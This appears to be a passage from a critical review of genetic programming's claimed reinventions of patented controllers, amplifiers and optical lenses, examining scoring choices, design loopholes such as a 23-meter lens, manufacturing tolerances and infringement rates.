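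The formula for the derivative constant can also give the wrong sign. It is proportional to the logarithm of the "ultimate gain", the feedback gain at which the plant starts to oscillate. For a three-lag plant with a gain of 1, the ultimate gain is 8 and the logarithm is positive. If the plant's own gain is 10, perhaps only because its output is measured in different units, the ultimate gain falls to 0.8. The logarithm is then negative, so the derivative term acts in the wrong direction. All six plants had a gain of 1, so this flaw could not affect the score. An engineer could rescale each plant before using the formula, but would have to know that this was necessary.

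### Rerunning Harold Black's problem

Harold Black invented the negative feedback amplifier at American Telephone and Telegraph in 1927. Long telephone lines needed many amplifiers in a row, and each added some distortion. Black's solution was to build an amplifier with far more gain than necessary and subtract a fraction of its output from its input. If the raw gain is A and the fraction is β, the overall gain is

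A / (1 + Aβ)

With A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the overall gain is 99.9, and halving A lowers it only to 99.8. The gain depends almost entirely on β, which simple, stable components can set, so feedback also reduces distortion.

Engineers resisted negative feedback. Black applied for a patent in 1928 and received it in 1937, and he recalled that the British Patent Office treated the application like one for a perpetual motion machine, although the company had 70 such amplifiers working. Koza's group reran the problem with genetic programming, counted the result as a reinvention, and wrote that once the problem is stated at a high level, Black's solution "flows almost effortlessly" from a run. They attributed the resistance to established beliefs, which a program doesn't have.

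They are probably right about the beliefs. The claim that the solution comes easily is less convincing, because how easily it comes depends on how the problem is stated. Negative feedback does extremely well if designs are scored on low distortion at a fixed, modest gain and the available parts can supply much more gain than that. It does terribly if they are scored on getting as much gain as possible from a given set of parts, since the amplifier above gives up 99.9% of its gain. Amplification was expensive in the 1920s, and many engineers would have judged an amplifier by something closer to the second score.

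Black first tried to make the vacuum tubes themselves less distorting. Before finding his solution, he reformulated the problem, deciding to accept an imperfect amplifier and remove the distortion from its output. Experimenters who rerun a solved problem already know the answer, and those who write distortion and surplus gain into the set-up have already made Black's reformulation. The rerun is therefore reasonable evidence that the circuit was easy to reach from the reformulated problem, but little evidence of how hard the reformulation was.

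### U.S. patent 6,847,851

In July 2002, Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter applied for a patent on controllers that genetic programming had produced and that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed before. They received it in 2005. Koza lists two results under the patent, a set of rules for tuning PID controllers and a group of three non-PID controllers.

A tuning rule turns a few measurements of a plant into the constants of its controller. The best-known rules are the ones that John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942. An engineer raises the feedback gain until the plant oscillates steadily, notes that gain (Kᵤ) and the period of the oscillation (Tᵤ), and sets

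Kₚ = 0.6Kᵤ, Kᵢ = 1.2Kᵤ/Tᵤ, K_d = 0.075KᵤTᵤ

Åström and Hägglund published improved rules in 1995 and showed that these outperformed the earlier rules on every plant in their four families. Koza reports that the evolved rules outperform both sets, and that the three new controllers outperform a PID controller tuned by either. One run took 28.8 days, compared with about 80 hours for each of the post-2000 circuits.

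Keane, Koza and Streeter (2002), in *Automatic Synthesis Using Genetic Programming of an Improved General-Purpose Controller*, tested their design on "industrially representative plants". Streeter, Keane and Koza (2003), in *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis*, also report that a general-purpose controller beat conventional ones on such plants. A general rule is more useful than the two-lag controller because an engineer could apply it to a plant that was never in the simulation. The search also improved on the human solution instead of matching it.

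The patent is good evidence that the designs were new but weaker evidence that they were better, since an examiner works from documents and does not run a rival controller. Koza's group itself remarked that almost any alternative solution counts as an improvement in some respect. Soltoggio simulated the earlier two-lag controller, not the patented rules, so those results neither confirm nor undermine the margins the inventors reported. Soltoggio's more general complaint, that evolved control methods often lack a mathematical proof of stability, does apply here. Thorough simulation can partly make up for that for a single plant, but a general tuning rule has to work on plants that nobody has simulated, and a controller that makes one of them unstable could damage it.

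## Lenses: six patented eyepieces and two comparisons with human designers

A computer can predict a lens's image very accurately by tracing rays of light through the glass, so a search has fewer simulator errors to exploit than it does with a circuit or a controller. A lens also has no motor to overload or feedback loop to become unstable. But experimenters still have to limit how large, complicated or hard to make the lens may be, and most of the trouble with evolved lenses comes from limits that were missing or too loose.

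### Scoring an eyepiece

An eyepiece is the group of lenses nearest the eye in a telescope or similar instrument. Its designer has to choose the number of lenses, their thicknesses and spacing, the curvature of every surface and the types of glass. No known procedure leads directly from requirements to a good design, so designers usually start with an existing design, often from a patent, and use software to adjust its dimensions. *LensDesigner* (2026), an AI agent for this work, likewise starts by retrieving an existing structure, and it checks its results by ray tracing.

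*Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming* (Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones, 2005) describes a search with no starting design and no fixed number of lenses. Each program in the population built a lens system from left to right. One instruction placed a spherical surface, moved some distance along the axis, and filled the space behind the surface with air or a glass from a manufacturer's catalog. Two surfaces with glass between them make a lens. If a second glass follows instead of air, the result is a doublet, two lenses cemented together. Each generation had about 75,000 programs, and the best designs appeared between generations 257 and 490.

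An ideal lens would gather all the light from one point in a scene at one point in the image. Real lenses fall short in characteristic ways called aberrations. In spherical aberration, rays through the edge of the lens focus at a different distance from rays through its center. Coma gives off-center points a comet-like tail, astigmatism focuses their light at two different distances, distortion bends straight lines, and chromatic aberration separates the colors. The score added up these errors and several others, and a lower total was better. These are the main weights for one of the six problems (the others were similar):

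| Source of penalty | Weight | When it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical aberration, coma, astigmatism, distortion, two kinds of chromatic aberration | 1,000 each | Always |
| Wrong focal length | 100 | Always |
| Too little distance from the last surface to the image | 100 | Always |
| Image surface too strongly curved | 25 | Always |
| Blur at the center, 70% of the way out, and the edge of the field | 200, 340, 400 | Always |
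| Number of lenses | 100 per lens | Only once the image was satisfactory |
| Number of types of glass | 100 per type | Only once the image was satisfactory |
| Overall width | 1 | Only once the image was satisfactory |

Koza and colleagues chose unequal weights to give the different optical errors roughly equal influence. The aberrations are a few thousandths in the units they used, so a weight of 1,000 turns each into a few points. For the eyepiece that Robert Tackaberry and Robert Muller patented in 1958, the six aberrations add up to about 23 points if the target for each is zero. Removing a single lens would subtract 100. If the penalty on lenses had applied from the start, it would probably have driven the population toward designs with one or two lenses and terrible images. Delaying the penalty avoids this, but then the number of lenses doesn't matter while the search is settling on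 a layout.

Other rules penalized useless designs. A system that was all air got a penalty high enough to rule it out. Without this rule, it might have done well on the most heavily weighted terms, because empty space bends no light and so has no aberrations. A system also got a large penalty if it formed its image inside itself or ended in glass pressed against the image. Koza and colleagues had evidently either foreseen these exploits or encountered them.

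### Six patents and five lenses

The six patents date from 1940 to 2000. The evolved designs compare with them as follows:

| Patent | Evolved design |
|---|---|
| König (1940) | Falls within claim 1; the same lens as for Tackaberry and Muller |
| Ludewig (1953) | Same number of lenses, surfaces and doublets; different in detail |
| Tackaberry and Muller (1958) | Falls outside claim 1 by one radius of curvature |
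| Scidmore (1968) | Six lenses, as in the patent, in one fewer group |
| Nagler (1985) | Ten lenses in two groups, where the patent has six in four |
| Koizumi and Watanabe (2000) | Same number of lenses in a different arrangement |

The infringing lens came from the run aimed at Tackaberry and Muller's eyepiece. It was slightly better than theirs on all nine characteristics that Koza and colleagues compared. For example, its distortion was 1.8%, while theirs was 2.4%. One of its radii was just outside the range in Tackaberry and Muller's first claim, apparently because of this improvement.

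The evolved lens did fall within the first claim of Albert König's older patent. That claim covers three converging elements separated by air, with gaps that add up to no more than a third of the focal length. In the evolved lens they add up to a tenth. Among other conditions on individual surfaces, the claim requires the bending power of the cemented surface to exceed a twelfth of the combined curvature of two surfaces that face each other. In the evolved lens, that power is 0.136, and the threshold calculated from its published dimensions is about 0.083.

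Tackaberry and Muller cited König's patent, and their eyepiece is a special case of König's. A search that comes close to their design is therefore likely to fall within König's broader claim. Broad claims also helped the search rediscover Campbell's filter and the 1939 PID patent, because the inventors had claimed a basic arrangement early.

It is hard to say how many of the six matched, because Koza and colleagues give inconsistent counts. Their abstract lists one infringing design, three with many of a patent's essential features, and "others" that were new, which makes six if there were two others. Their results section lists all of these plus a design that came very close to infringing, which makes at least seven. The individual accounts describe only five evolved lenses, because one lens is used for both the König and Tackaberry-Muller patents. The infringement rate is therefore one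 in six by patent, but would be one in five by lens.

The evolved counterpart to Maximillian Ludewig's eyepiece beat the patented one on eight of nine characteristics and was about 0.1% worse on the ninth. But one lens in the published design curves inward on both sides and is 1.34 units wide and only 0.01 units thick at the center. At a width of 40 millimeters, its center would be 0.3 millimeters thick, and an optician would struggle to grind and polish it without bending or breaking it. The published score has no term for minimum thickness, and any thickness limit in the representation evidently allowed 0.01. The penalty on overall width slightly favors thin lenses.

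Albert Nagler's patent has four design goals: a very wide field of view, little astigmatism at its edge, low aberrations generally, and a compact system of six lenses. The evolved design covered a field of 70 degrees with comparable optical performance but used ten lenses. These have only 12 surfaces in total, so they must be cemented into two stacks, one of four lenses and one of six.

The four extra lenses added 400 points to the penalty, far more than the aberrations were likely to contribute. A smaller system with a satisfactory image would therefore have scored much better, but the search evidently did not find one. This may be because the penalty took effect late, when the design already depended on all ten lenses. Removing a lens from a finished optical system usually ruins the image. Koza and colleagues count the result as duplicating the patent's function, which is fair for the image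 but not for the compactness that Nagler also wanted.

The late penalty did not always fail this way. The evolved design for Wright Scidmore's problem had six lenses, the same as the patent, and one fewer surface. Noboru Koizumi and Naomi Watanabe wanted fewer than six lenses, a field wider than 55 degrees and less than 6% distortion. The evolved design for their problem had five lenses, a field of 65 degrees and 5.78% distortion, with a layout unlike theirs. It is a good example of a functional match, at least on the goals the inventors wrote down.

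### A contest with nearly identical winners

Koza's group compared its eyepieces with patents, each of which records what one inventor chose to protect. A contest at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference allows a different comparison, because many experts worked on the same problem, called the monochromatic quartet. Contestants had to design a four-lens system for light of a single wavelength, with a focal length of 100 millimeters and a field of view of 30 degrees. All four lenses had to be made of the same ordinary glass, have spherical surfaces, and be at least 2 millimeters thick. Distortion had to stay below 1%. The score was the average size of the blur at 0, 10.5, and 15 degrees off the axis.

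*Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reprints the full rules, including "there is no upper limit on the size of the lens".

Contestants submitted 44 designs. *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from Lambda Research, the company behind the design program OSLO, describes the top five as essentially the same. Beaulieu and colleagues report that the best 11 fell into two families. The organizers concluded that these were probably the best designs possible, and programmers began using the winner to test search algorithms. This agreement suggests that the problem has few good solutions, at least among those experts would think to try. But the contestants also had similar tools, and three of the top five designs came from OSLO.

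The winning design is also impractical. Its published dimensions include a piece of glass 218 millimeters thick, in a system with a focal length of 100 millimeters. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (Williamson, 1992) traces a solution to ideas from photographic lenses and lenses used to make microchips. Williamson concedes that nobody could call it practical, but notes that the problem did not require it to be. The rules also banned mirrors, and a design that used them scored significantly better. Williamson writes that even the best possible answer is "local to the space defined by a given set of constraints".

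Beaulieu and colleagues tried the problem with a genetic algorithm that adjusted 15 numbers, including the thicknesses, gaps and curvatures. They capped every thickness and gap at 250 millimeters. After 30 runs, their best design had an average blur of 0.0019 millimeters, compared with 0.0024 for the best human design in the same software. They then adjusted it slightly with genetic programming, which reduced the blur to 0.0016. The layout differed from both human families, and the system was about 568 millimeters long from the first surface to the last, compared with 345 for the human winner.

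When they started genetic programming from four flat plates of glass instead, the best result was 0.0039, about 60% worse than the human winner. This was a hard test of designing from nothing, because they had restricted the program to mostly small changes. Still, the record-setting design depended on a good starting point from another search.

### The lens that was over 20 meters thick

The group later worked with Simon Thibault, an optical designer, and switched to evolution strategies. These methods also adjust a fixed list of numbers, but they learn during the run how large the random changes should be. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, give these results for the quartet:

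| Design | Average blur (mm) |
|---|---|
| Best human design | 0.00218 |
| Best of the second human family | 0.00250 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.00393 |
| Evolved with SA-ES | 0.00167 |

CMA-ES and SA-ES are evolution strategies. The main difference is that CMA-ES also learns which numbers to change together. The CMA-ES design would have placed in the middle of the 1990 contest. In their Humies entry, Gagné and colleagues describe one evolved design as significantly better than the contest's best and the other, which must be the CMA-ES design, as an apparent rediscovery of a human solution. The SA-ES design had 23% less blur than the human winner but was 23 meters long.

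This is the source of the 20-meter lens anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues, who cite a report on the 1990 contest and a paper by Gagné's team. Two details in the anecdote are wrong. The evolved design beat its rivals by 23%, not by a factor of two. A factor of about two appears in the team's work on another lens, so the two results may have been mixed up. The rivals were contest entries by human experts who used optimization software, not simply the output of another algorithm.

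The organizers had expressly left size unlimited, and the human contestants also used that freedom, with a piece of glass more than twice as thick as the focal length. The evolved lens went further. It won legitimately under the contest's rules but would be useless in a camera, so whether to call it an exploit depends on whether the purpose was to win the contest or to make a usable lens.

Some simple optics may explain why extra length helped. The formulas for an ideal image treat the sine of an angle as equal to the angle itself. The true value is

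sin φ = φ − φ³/6 + …

and aberrations come from the terms after the first. Halving an angle cuts φ³/6 to an eighth. A longer system has more room to bend the light gently, so if length costs nothing, a search that minimizes blur has a reason to keep increasing it. The 250-millimeter cap had prevented this in the earlier runs.

Another gap in the contest's score was that it measured blur at only three angles, so a lens could be worse between them without losing points. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues plotted the blur across the whole field for the CMA-ES design and the human winner, and found the human design more uniform. Both evolved designs also had 2.7 to 3.9 times as much field curvature as the human ones. The human designers worked to the same three angles, so their more even image presumably came from habit or from settings in their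 software.

### An evolved lens against a consultant's design

The group's other comparison used a commercial problem. A client had hired the National Optics Institute (INO) in Quebec to design a lens that would form an image on an electronic sensor in near-infrared light. This specification did limit size. The lens and sensor together had to be less than 44 millimeters long, each element had to be under 30 millimeters across, and there had to be more than 15 millimeters of space behind the last lens. At least 75% of the light from a point had to fall within a circle 15 micrometers in diameter. INO's designer worked on it for about 40 hours, all that the client's budget allowed.

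Both the INO lens and the evolved one had five elements, although the specification as printed requires fewer than five. Their converging and diverging elements were in different orders. The evolved lens had a less regular form, with two thick elements at the end, and bent the rays more abruptly.

On paper, the evolved lens was clearly better. Thibault and colleagues put its advantage in spot size (the size of the blur from a single point) at almost a factor of two. Gagné and colleagues used the diameter that contains 75% of the light and reported 11.68 micrometers against 33.3 for the INO lens, nearly a factor of three. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because 33.3 micrometers is far above the 15-micrometer requirement, yet Thibault and colleagues describe the INO lens as just within the specification.

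No factory makes a lens exactly to its design, so Thibault and colleagues then tested the designs against manufacturing errors, a step called tolerancing. They assumed typical errors, such as thicknesses and gaps wrong by up to 0.1 millimeters and lenses off-center by the same amount, and allowed the sensor distance to be readjusted. They first varied one error at a time to see which harmed performance most, then simulated 20 builds of each design with random errors in everything at once.

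| | INO lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spot size from the worst single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Growth in the best of 20 builds | 158% | 225% |
| Average growth over 20 builds | 300% | 850% |
| Growth in the worst of 20 builds | 500% | 1,900% |
| Spot size that 10% of builds would beat | 13 micrometers | 15 micrometers |
| Spot size that 50% would beat | 25 micrometers | 34 micrometers |
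| Spot size that 90% would beat | 32 micrometers | 63 micrometers |

The evolved lens lost its advantage even in the best tenth of builds, and at the 90% level its spot was twice as large as the INO lens's. Thibault and colleagues describe the evolved lens as up to four times more sensitive to manufacturing error. That figure fits the worst builds (1,900% for the evolved lens against 500% for the INO lens), but the average ratio was closer to three.

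Twenty builds are few for estimating the 90% level, which depends on the two or three worst. There is about a 12% chance that 20 random builds would include none from the worst tenth of all possible builds. The spot sizes are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion is more secure because the one-at-a-time test does not depend on random sampling and shows an even larger difference. The main problem in that test was the thickness of the second element for the evolved lens and the centering of the third element for the INO lens.

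The abrupt bending is a plausible cause of much of this. Light crossing a surface obeys

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indexes on the two sides and the angles are measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Suppose a ray leaves glass with an index of 1.5, and the surface is tilted slightly by mistake. If the ray meets the surface at 10 degrees, its direction changes by about half the tilt. At 35 degrees, it changes by 1.4 times the tilt. A design can use steep angles and still form a sharp image if later surfaces cancel the errors from earlier ones, but the cancellation has to survive the factory.

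Thibault and colleagues did not find the result surprising. They note that nothing in the search favored designs that tolerate errors, whereas human designers discard awkward shapes from experience, a judgment that is hard to quantify. They suggest adding tolerances to the score. The group had already done something similar with cost, by running a search that optimized for both image quality and low cost. One resulting design put 75% of the light within exactly 15 micrometers, at an estimated cost well below that of the INO lens.

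Gagné and colleagues entered the work in the 2007 Humies under three of the criteria, including success in a competition against people. They listed Thibault's analysis among their supporting papers and still called the evolved lenses better than those of INO's experts. That is true of the lenses as designed, and the specification measured only the design. The evolved lens could still be useful, since a factory could make it to tighter tolerances at a higher price. But a client who bought both lenses from an ordinary workshop would probably prefer INO's.

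### How many lenses one score allows

The five winners among the 44 human entries were nearly identical, but a search designed to collect alternatives suggests that different designs can score well. *Lens-Descriptor Guided Evolutionary Algorithm for Optimization of Complex Optical Systems* (Antonov, Tukker and colleagues, 2026) applies such a search, LDG-EA, to the double-Gauss lens, a classic camera design with six elements. The researchers work at Leiden University and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines.

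The score was

F = (blur)² + Σ wₖPₖ²

where each P is a penalty and w is its weight. The penalties cover lost rays, impossible shapes, lenses or gaps too thin to make, too little room for the sensor, and the wrong focal length. The minimum-thickness term would have ruled out a lens like the very thin one in the evolved Ludewig eyepiece.

LDG-EA sorts designs into classes by which way each surface curves and which of 120 glasses each element uses. In each of 15 rounds, it picks 50 classes and searches each for local minima, meaning designs that no small change would improve. Later rounds favor the kinds of classes that gave the best results. A run takes about an hour on a large computer.

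Over five runs, the search found an average of 14,741 candidate minima in 636 classes. A standard evolution strategy with the same number of evaluations found about 400 solutions.

The figure of 636 largely reflects how many different classes the search tried, since it could visit at most 750 per run. There are at least a trillion classes in all, and many differ only in the type of glass, which a patent claim might not mention. Not all the candidates were good lenses, either. Their scores ranged from 0.0007 to 2.0, where lower is better. A stricter count is 36, the number of different LDG-EA designs in one run that scored better than the standard method's second-best design. That is still a lot of competitive alternatives for a single score, given that the number of lenses and their basic layout were already fixed.

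The eyepiece searches had more freedom because they could also choose the number of lenses. As might be expected with so many local minima, most of their designs met the optical goals without reproducing the patented layout. The quartet allowed much less choice, with four lenses and one type of glass, but the evolved designs still included a layout that none of the leading contestants had submitted.

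Antonov and colleagues want many candidates because cost, available glass and tolerance to manufacturing errors are difficult to include reliably in the search. Engineers can use the candidates as starting points and choose among them on those criteria. None of the candidates beat the best conventional design. After final adjustment, the best LDG-EA lens scored 0.0003, against 0.00007 for a tuned version of the reference double-Gauss, meaning its blur was roughly twice as large.

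## How often the designs matched, and how much the experimenters supplied

By the end of 2003, genetic programming had matched 21 patented inventions. According to *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, a list from Koza's group, 11 of the evolved designs infringed the earlier patent and 10 did the same job with a structure outside its claims. One of the infringing designs was for the six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and the other 10 were for the 15 older inventions. Of the six eyepiece designs, which came later, one infringed.

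| Group | Inventions | Infringing matches | Functional matches | Infringing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older inventions on the 2003 list | 15 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Eyepieces patented from 1940 to 2000 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| All | 27 | 12 | 15 | 44% |

The group itself judged whether the evolved designs infringed the patents. A patent examiner had independently found each invention new, but that doesn't settle whether an evolved design falls within its claims. The group had little reason to bias its judgments, since both kinds of match counted as human-competitive. Still, the rates are so small that one borderline case can change them a lot. One lens fell outside Tackaberry and Muller's claim because of a single radius. Counting it as infringing would have doubled the eyepiece rate, and American courts sometimes treat a trivially different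 device as infringing.

Six patents are too few to estimate the infringement rate precisely. If the true rate were one-half, six attempts would still produce at most one infringing design 11% of the time. Two groups of six would produce two or fewer in total only about 2% of the time, so the rate for these 12 is probably below one-half. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 2% to 48%. Even that overstates the precision, because it treats the 12 as independent random draws, when the group chose the patents and one lens served for two of them.

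### Why the older inventions matched more often

One possible reason is that the older problems were simpler. Passive filters seem to leave less choice of structure than transistor circuits. But the search missed the claims of five of the six eyepiece patents, even though an eyepiece has only a handful of parts, all glass with spherical surfaces. Simplicity doesn't help much when a claim specifies numerical ranges as well as an arrangement.

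The breadth of the claims is a better explanation, and the eyepieces come close to a controlled test of it. One evolved lens fell within König's broad 1940 claim but outside Tackaberry and Muller's narrower 1958 claim. The lens and the search that produced it were the same in both comparisons, so the outcomes differed only because of the patents' wording.

The choice of problems probably made broad claims more common among the older inventions. The 2003 list gives the basis for calling each result human-competitive. Eleven of the 15 older results qualify partly because the original invention was an achievement in its field when first discovered, and the other four also have some basis besides a patent. The six newer circuits qualify only on the basis of a patent. The older group therefore consists largely of landmark inventions, which tend to have broad claims.

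The two groups also differ in how a match got onto the list. For the newer circuits, the experimenters picked a patent, ran the search and compared the result with that patent. Some of the older matches came from recognizing a known structure in the search's output. The lowpass filter problem alone accounts for three entries, which match inventions by Campbell, Zobel and Cauer. Koza lists four other entries, including the amplifiers and the electronic thermometer, against "numerous patents" rather than a single one.

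An evolved design is much more likely to match a patent when there are several it could match. Suppose a design has a one-in-six chance of infringing any particular patent on its subject. If the experimenters compare it with three such patents, its chance of infringing at least one is 42%. With six patents the chance is 67%, the same as the rate for the older group. Nobody recorded how many patents each early design could have matched, so the calculation shows only that this effect could be large enough to explain the gap. Broad claims and after-the-fact recognition probably both contributed.

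### Koza's explanation for the misses

Koza gives two reasons why some designs did not match the patented ones. A set of engineering requirements usually has many solutions, and nothing in the program favors the inventor's. The score also leaves out some of what the inventor considered.

An evolved design outside the patent's claims may be just as good as the patented one if the problem has half a dozen good solutions, but it may be worse if the score omitted something the inventor cared about. The eyepieces include both cases. The five-lens design for Koizumi and Watanabe's problem met their stated goals with a different layout, while the ten-lens design for Nagler's problem lacked the compactness he wanted.

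The infringement rate can't show whether the misses came from omitted requirements or from the problem having many good solutions, but repeating the search with a fuller specification might. Each added requirement rules out some designs, but not the patented one if that design meets it. If omitted requirements explain most of the misses, adding them should therefore raise the rate. If the rate stayed at one in six even after the experimenters had specified everything the inventor wanted, the problem would have many good solutions.

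Koza also concludes that most of the results that duplicated a patent's function were novel. That conclusion rests on the two groups of six. Across all 27 inventions the majority is narrow, at 15 to 12, and among the older inventions novel results are the minority.

The match rate also depends on how strict the comparison is. Koza and colleagues credit three more eyepiece designs with many of a patent's essential features, and counting those as matches would raise the eyepiece rate to four in six. A search can apparently arrive at an inventor's idea much more often than at the exact structure claimed in the patent.

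### What the experimenters knew in advance

People who set out to reinvent a circuit have already read the patent. Their knowledge of the design could in several ways influence how they set up the search, so that they supply part of the solution themselves.

The experimenters supplied the parts, among other things. Many groups took them from engineers' standard formats, which, as Koza points out, include no theory of how a design behaves.

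Even a standard parts list gives the search some design knowledge. Integrators and differentiators are standard because generations of engineers found them useful in controllers, and a search that starts with them doesn't have to repeat that discovery. A search for a PID controller starts with all three ingredients (a gain, an integrator and a differentiator) and only has to connect them properly and set their values.

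Experimenters also make decisions when they set up the test fixture, such as the number of inputs and outputs. The weights determine which faults matter most, and experimenters can adjust them when a run goes wrong.

Performance targets are a subtler kind of help. An experimenter who takes a target from a patent has good reason to think that at least one design meets it. Inventors often lack that assurance, as Black did while working on distortion in the 1920s. If the experimenter's run fails, the cause is probably a mistake in the set-up or a shortage of computing, so it makes sense to keep debugging.

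The patent also makes success easy to recognize. In *Origin of the Patents*, a 2001 interview, MIT Technology Review asked Koza how soon the program would produce inventions nobody had thought of. He answered, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." Finding out would have required a human expert to evaluate tens of thousands of surviving designs. With a patented target, the experimenters knew what to measure and when to stop.

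In the same interview, Koza said that the group would end its project on recent patents when it had six. It had two at the time and was working on four more. Because six was the group's own goal, the final total can't be read as six successes from a fixed sample. The group may have had no failures, but it could also have replaced a patent that proved too difficult.

For the recent circuits and the eyepieces, the runs mostly didn't reproduce the patented structures, which they should have done if the set-ups had implicitly contained them. Hindsight may have made those problems solvable, but it evidently didn't determine the answers. The hindsight objection is stronger for the older inventions, whose structures the experimenters knew from textbooks and which the search matched more often. It is weakest for the tuning rules that the group patented, since there was no earlier version to copy.

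### The "clean hands" policy

Koza's group tried to supply as little knowledge about circuits as possible, a policy that *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* calls a "clean hands" orientation. The group used the same techniques for all six recent patents and left out subroutines, the reusable pieces of circuit it had allowed in the run that found Cauer's filter. At least two of the six patented circuits, the variable capacitor and the high-current load, rely heavily on repeated pieces, so subroutines would have been an obvious help.

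The experimenters did not even remove circuits that drew enormous currents or had no connection to the input, the output or the power supply. Resistors and capacitors could take values across ten orders of magnitude, although practical work calls for only about three.

Koza and colleagues define the "yield" of an automated method as what it delivers relative to the intelligence its human users supply. They define a related term, "routineness", as the effort needed to move from one problem to another in the same field. They conclude that genetic programming routinely delivers high-yield results.

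The evidence for routineness is fairly good, because the same techniques worked on six different circuits. Yield is harder to assess. Koza and colleagues can list what they withheld, but there is no unit for measuring how much that amounts to, and someone who thinks writing the score is most of the work will judge the yield differently from the same facts.

Researchers can measure the value of one kind of help by running a search with and without it. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reproduces some results of this kind from Thanwa Sripramong's 2001 doctoral thesis. Sripramong gave some runs a library of small, familiar sub-circuits, such as the current mirror, which copies a current from one branch of a circuit to another.

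| Library | Population | Last generation | Circuits evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10,000 | Over 199 | 2,000,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 15 | 80,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 17 | 90,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 18 | 95,000 |
| No | Growing to 1,704 | 108 | 167,086 |
| Yes | Growing to 463 | 31 | 13,193 |
| Yes | Growing to 420 | 20 | 8,720 |

The library cut the number of evaluations by a factor of at least 21 with a fixed population and 13 to 19 with a growing one. There were only seven runs, and growing the population made a comparable difference without any circuit knowledge (a factor of 12 between the two runs without the library). Even so, a few textbook sub-circuits evidently saved a great deal of computing, and the runs on the six recent patents did not use them.

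A rule against circuits that draw too much current is knowledge about electronics, and any buyer would also require it. Withholding it made the demonstration more impressive but left the specification less complete. Koza and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, calling the clean-hands orientation "entirely irrelevant to a practicing engineer". Its purpose was to prove that evolution could solve a certain type of problem, whereas an engineer wants the best available circuit and will happily start from a known one.

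### How a bare wire can beat an amplifier

Some knowledge is hard to withhold because the search makes no progress without it. Koza and colleagues give the example of an amplifier scored on three properties. It should make a signal larger (gain) without shifting its level (bias) or altering its shape (distortion). If the three have equal weight, a plain wire scores very well even though it doesn't amplify, because it adds no bias or distortion.

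To see the problem in numbers, suppose that each property contributes a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst case likely to occur, and that the target is 40 decibels of gain, a hundredfold increase in voltage. The score, where lower is better, is

F = (40 − gain)/40 + bias + distortion

The wire has a gain of 0 decibels and scores 1. According to Koza and colleagues, even a single badly used transistor can supply 10 decibels, which roughly triples the voltage and lowers the first term to 0.75. The transistor circuit therefore beats the wire only if its bias and distortion add up to less than 0.25, which is unlikely in a random first attempt. A finished amplifier would score close to 0, but almost every small step from the wire toward it makes the score worse.

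In the lowpass filter problem, by contrast, the first useful component cut the wire's error to a sixth. The scoring explains the difference, since the search method and the starting wire could be the same in both cases. A population can get stuck among circuits that have no distortion but are useless.

The remedy is to give gain priority in the scoring. In the example, an extra penalty of 2 for any circuit with less than 10 decibels of gain would raise the wire's score to 3. A circuit that reaches 10 decibels can't score worse than 2.75, so all such circuits would beat the wire. Koza and colleagues did something similar, heavily rewarding any circuit that delivered at least 10 decibels. The importance of gain is obvious to anyone who knows what an amplifier is for, but the experimenters had to build it into the scoring because the program had no other source for that information.

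This was part of a project to evolve amplifiers to commercial standards, with a score made up of 16 measurements from five test fixtures. One fixture included simulated circuitry that did part of the scoring arithmetic itself. Among other things, it calculated a "direction cosine", which compares the shape of a circuit's output with the shape of the ideal output:

cosine = ∫ d(t)·g(t) dt / (‖d‖·‖g‖)

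In the fixture, g is the circuit's output and d is the difference between its two inputs, which the amplifier is supposed to enlarge. The bars stand for the overall size of each signal. Dividing by them removes any effect of loudness, so a perfect match in shape gives 1. Koza and colleagues included this measurement to check that a candidate did something resembling amplification, which a human designer would take for granted. The measurement couldn't have been enough by itself, because the two test inputs were equally strong and had different frequencies. A wire that passed one of them to the output would get about 0.71, by a hand calculation.

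Koza and colleagues also had to weight the other requirements, and they scaled the weights so that each requirement would contribute the same penalty, 30,000, in a likely worst case. For many requirements, such as the supply current, they set the penalty to zero once the circuit reached a satisfactory level. Further improvement then didn't affect the score, so nobody had to decide how much extra gain was worth a little extra current. The early filter score had no such cutoff.

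The group supplied some of the design knowledge in this project. It built in a differential pair, a standard first stage for such amplifiers, and provided two-transistor building blocks from the engineering literature. It also narrowed the range of component values and penalized circuits that drew too much current. Even with this help, the target in these runs was a modest 40 decibels, compared with 100 for the commercial amplifier that inspired the project.

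Neither of the two runs that Koza and colleagues describe produced a circuit that met every requirement. The best circuit from the first run, found in generation 120, met all of them except the limit on supply current, drawing 30 milliamperes. For the second run, they changed the scale of the supply-current penalty by hand to one they considered more realistic. With that change, the best circuit met the supply-current limit, but its bias current was 112 nanoamperes, above the maximum of 80.

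All 11 full runs on the recent patents had succeeded, with much less help. However, the scores in published work of that kind rarely had as many as four elements, while the unfinished project's score had 16. Two runs from that project aren't enough for a firm comparison, but they suggest that the perfect record was partly due to short specifications.

### Random search and hill climbing

The experimenters also supplied a great deal of computing, so a cruder search might have done as well. Koza reports that the group's results became more numerous and more impressive as its computers got faster. Its slowest machine produced no human-competitive results, while the last one, almost 14,000 times as fast, produced 12. But the number of results did not rise consistently with speed. A machine from the late 1990s also produced 12, and its successor, seven times faster, produced only two. The group's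 methods and choice of problems were also changing over the same years.

Generation 0 of every run is in effect a random search. For König's eyepiece, the best design in generation 0 was a single lens that roughly focused the central rays and met none of the patent's other requirements, while the final design had four lenses.

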